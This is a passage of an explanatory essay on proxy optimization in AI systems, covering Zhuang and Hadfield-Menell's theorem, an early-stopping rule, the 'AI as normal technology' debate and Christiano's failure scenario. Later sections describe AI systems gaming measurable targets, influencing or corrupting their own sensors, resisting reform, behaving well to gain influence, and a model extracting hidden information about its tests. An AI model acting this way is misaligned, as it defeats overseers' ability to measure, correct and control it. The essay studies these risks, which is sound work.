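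Some effects on users' opinions and habits also persist after their cause is removed. Switching off X's algorithmic feed did not return users' political views to what they had been, and late-night viewing on the Chinese video platform was still higher eight weeks after its sleep reminders stopped.

Each system in these cases did a limited job, and courts, doctors, journalists and rival companies kept working outside it, which put some limit on the harm. Whether the risk from more capable systems is manageable depends partly on whether that remains true.

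### When updating a proxy works in theory

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that optimizing an incomplete proxy can destroy value, and then ask when regular updates prevent this. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, but the software's objective includes only J < L of them. Utility U and a cost C both rise with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another.

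If optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the software could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy includes.

Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because attention and screen space are limited. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The figures below start from an invented ranking and assume that the software reduces the other two attributes by equal amounts, and that neither can fall below zero.

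| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves throughout, while utility rises by 4 and then falls below its starting point.

Here the damage stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where utility falls without limit, and it requires two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

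In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth criticizes both conditions. Omitted attributes may have a floor that keeps the final state better than the starting one. The condition on feasible states also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, though proxies can plainly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things get. Neth proposes a replacement that is easier to judge. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any possible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. If this holds, optimizing the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Neth stresses that this is a long-run result. It doesn't show how soon the decline begins, and a company may stop optimizing long before then.

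Updating helps because the right proxy changes as the world does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is how much utility it adds for each unit of the budget it uses. In the recommender, this equals 1/(2sᵢ), where sᵢ is the attribute's level. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy for that moment. Once all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and the software should stop. If it has already raised revenue and engagement to 7 and lowered diversity and well-being to 1, then diversity and well-being belong in the proxy instead.

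Regularly updating the software's objective is guaranteed to improve outcomes until the most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, provided four conditions hold. People must know which attributes are currently most sensitive. The software must not waste resources, so that it lowers an attribute left out of its objective only to raise one that is included. It must change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. And it must not interfere with people changing its objective. If the software might waste resources, the only plan that rules out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

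YouTube comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since its engineers can test a new ranking for a week and change the weights. Robodebt did not meet the condition about speed, because the government sent notices far faster than anyone settled the legal question.

Neth's main objection is that finding the sensitivities requires measuring the omitted attributes and their effect on utility, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He thinks a more modest plan is plausible, in which people stop when things seem to be getting worse, build a better proxy and try again. They would only need to tell whether things are getting better or worse. But the effects may be delayed, as when Facebook's feed with fewer quality measures looked better after a month and worse after two years. Something other than the software may also have caused the decline.

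### Stopping before the decline

An operator could also stop before any harm appears. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They represent each possible way of behaving as a point in a many-sided solid, based on how often the software takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction through this solid, and θ is the angle between the true reward and the proxy.

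If θ is under 90 degrees and learning starts inside the solid, moving towards the proxy at first increases the true reward too. When the path reaches a face of the solid it has to turn and slide along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. Each turn brings another risk of this. The proxy also rises more slowly after each turn, and the stopping rule uses that slowdown as its signal:

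stop when (gain in proxy) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain)

If the proxy could be 30 degrees off, sin θ is 0.5, and training should stop when the proxy rises at less than half its steepest possible rate. At 10 degrees the threshold falls to 17 percent, so training can go further with a more accurate proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early also gave up reward that further training would have earned, on average between 10 and 44 percent depending on the environment.

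The 19.3 percent figure is not an estimate for deployed systems, because nobody chooses their proxies at random. The guarantee also requires an upper limit on the angle θ. If the operator sets that limit too low, the result can in the worst case be as bad as with no rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, so the operator still needs some independent way to judge the goal, but does not need to use it constantly. The health-care company and the Australian government had made no such estimate when they deployed their systems.

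### Why ordinary institutions might cope

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will stay in control of AI. They expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt. They also list ways to make AI safe without relying on a system's own values or having a person approve every decision: audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-outs, strict limits on a system's access, reversible actions and simpler programs that oversee more capable ones.

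They also expect companies to want control over their AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Where a company can push the cost of its errors onto others, they want regulation to make the company bear it. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

That account also fits Zillow, and it explains why repair was slow where other people bore the harm. But four car companies are a small sample, and a crash is easy to see and to trace to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor name social media as a field where the outcome was different. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed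 antibiotics for sepsis. They give this as one reason hospitals and courts are slow to adopt complex models. However, hospitals were already using the tool, and slow adoption of complex methods does little to protect against a proxy as simple as Robodebt's.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the future depends on a prediction that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. They call their forecast a median outcome, leave out military AI, and say they do not know what follows the stage they describe. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that a technology is not normal just because its effects are gradual at first. The objection is fair, because people can count on time to adapt only while the effects stay gradual. Manageable risks may also still need rules, and a review in the online law journal Jotwell says that Narayanan and Kapoor's case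 does not extend to laws on present harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs.

### When repair needs its own proxy

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) accepts that people will repair bad proxies "for a while", but worries about what happens later. He argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, and badly for goals such as helping the voter work out what is true. Machine learning widens the gap between the two by making trial and error far more powerful.

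Christiano argues that as systems grow more complex, people will no longer be able to find and fix failures by reasoning about them. They will use trial and error for repairs too, and the repair process will then be optimized for a measurable target of its own. Eventually, millions of systems optimizing simple goals will resist large attempts at reform. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for some time.

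The essay offers no data, but the cases show the mechanism it describes on a small scale. YouTube corrects watch time with a model that predicts survey answers, and OpenAI uses language models to grade its tests for emotional reliance. At both companies, people still choose the target and can compare it with something else.

A commenter under the essay doubts that the process would go far. A system told to reduce crime might lengthen the crime-report form, but people would soon notice and correct this, and the system would have to survive many such corrections before finding a trick nobody noticed. This describes repair today well, but the argument assumes that people remain the best at reasoning about new situations and can always turn the system off. Christiano expects both to stop being true. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined a world that had delegated its work to something like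 100 billion AI workers. People would have no alternative to these workers, who could prevent them from reversing the change.

The difficulty is greater if a system can influence its own measurement. In the discussion under the essay, Carl Shulman quoted an earlier piece by Christiano, in which he argued that controlling what the sensors show is often easier than making the world good. Every remedy above relies on someone whose view of the goal the system has not influenced, such as a designer checking sensitivities or an expert estimating an angle. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden information about its tests, but METR could see that it had. Christiano replied to Shulman that attempts to corrupt sensors would probably leave hints that a weaker AI could catch, and that this defence would fail only quite late. His median expectation in 2019 was that people would solve the problem well enough to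 avoid catastrophe.

Shulman thinks a long, slow decline is unlikely. He expects that if people have fairly trustworthy AI, they will use it to build better systems and undo things like click-maximization faster. If they can no longer do this, he expects them to soon lose nearly all control.

Christiano also gives a reason to distrust a good repair record. He describes a second danger from systems that behave well because good behaviour wins them influence, and notes that people may not invest in protection until they have had a clear warning. If operators fix every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as that warning. Quick repairs would then be evidence that the operators are competent, but could also lead them to prepare too little.
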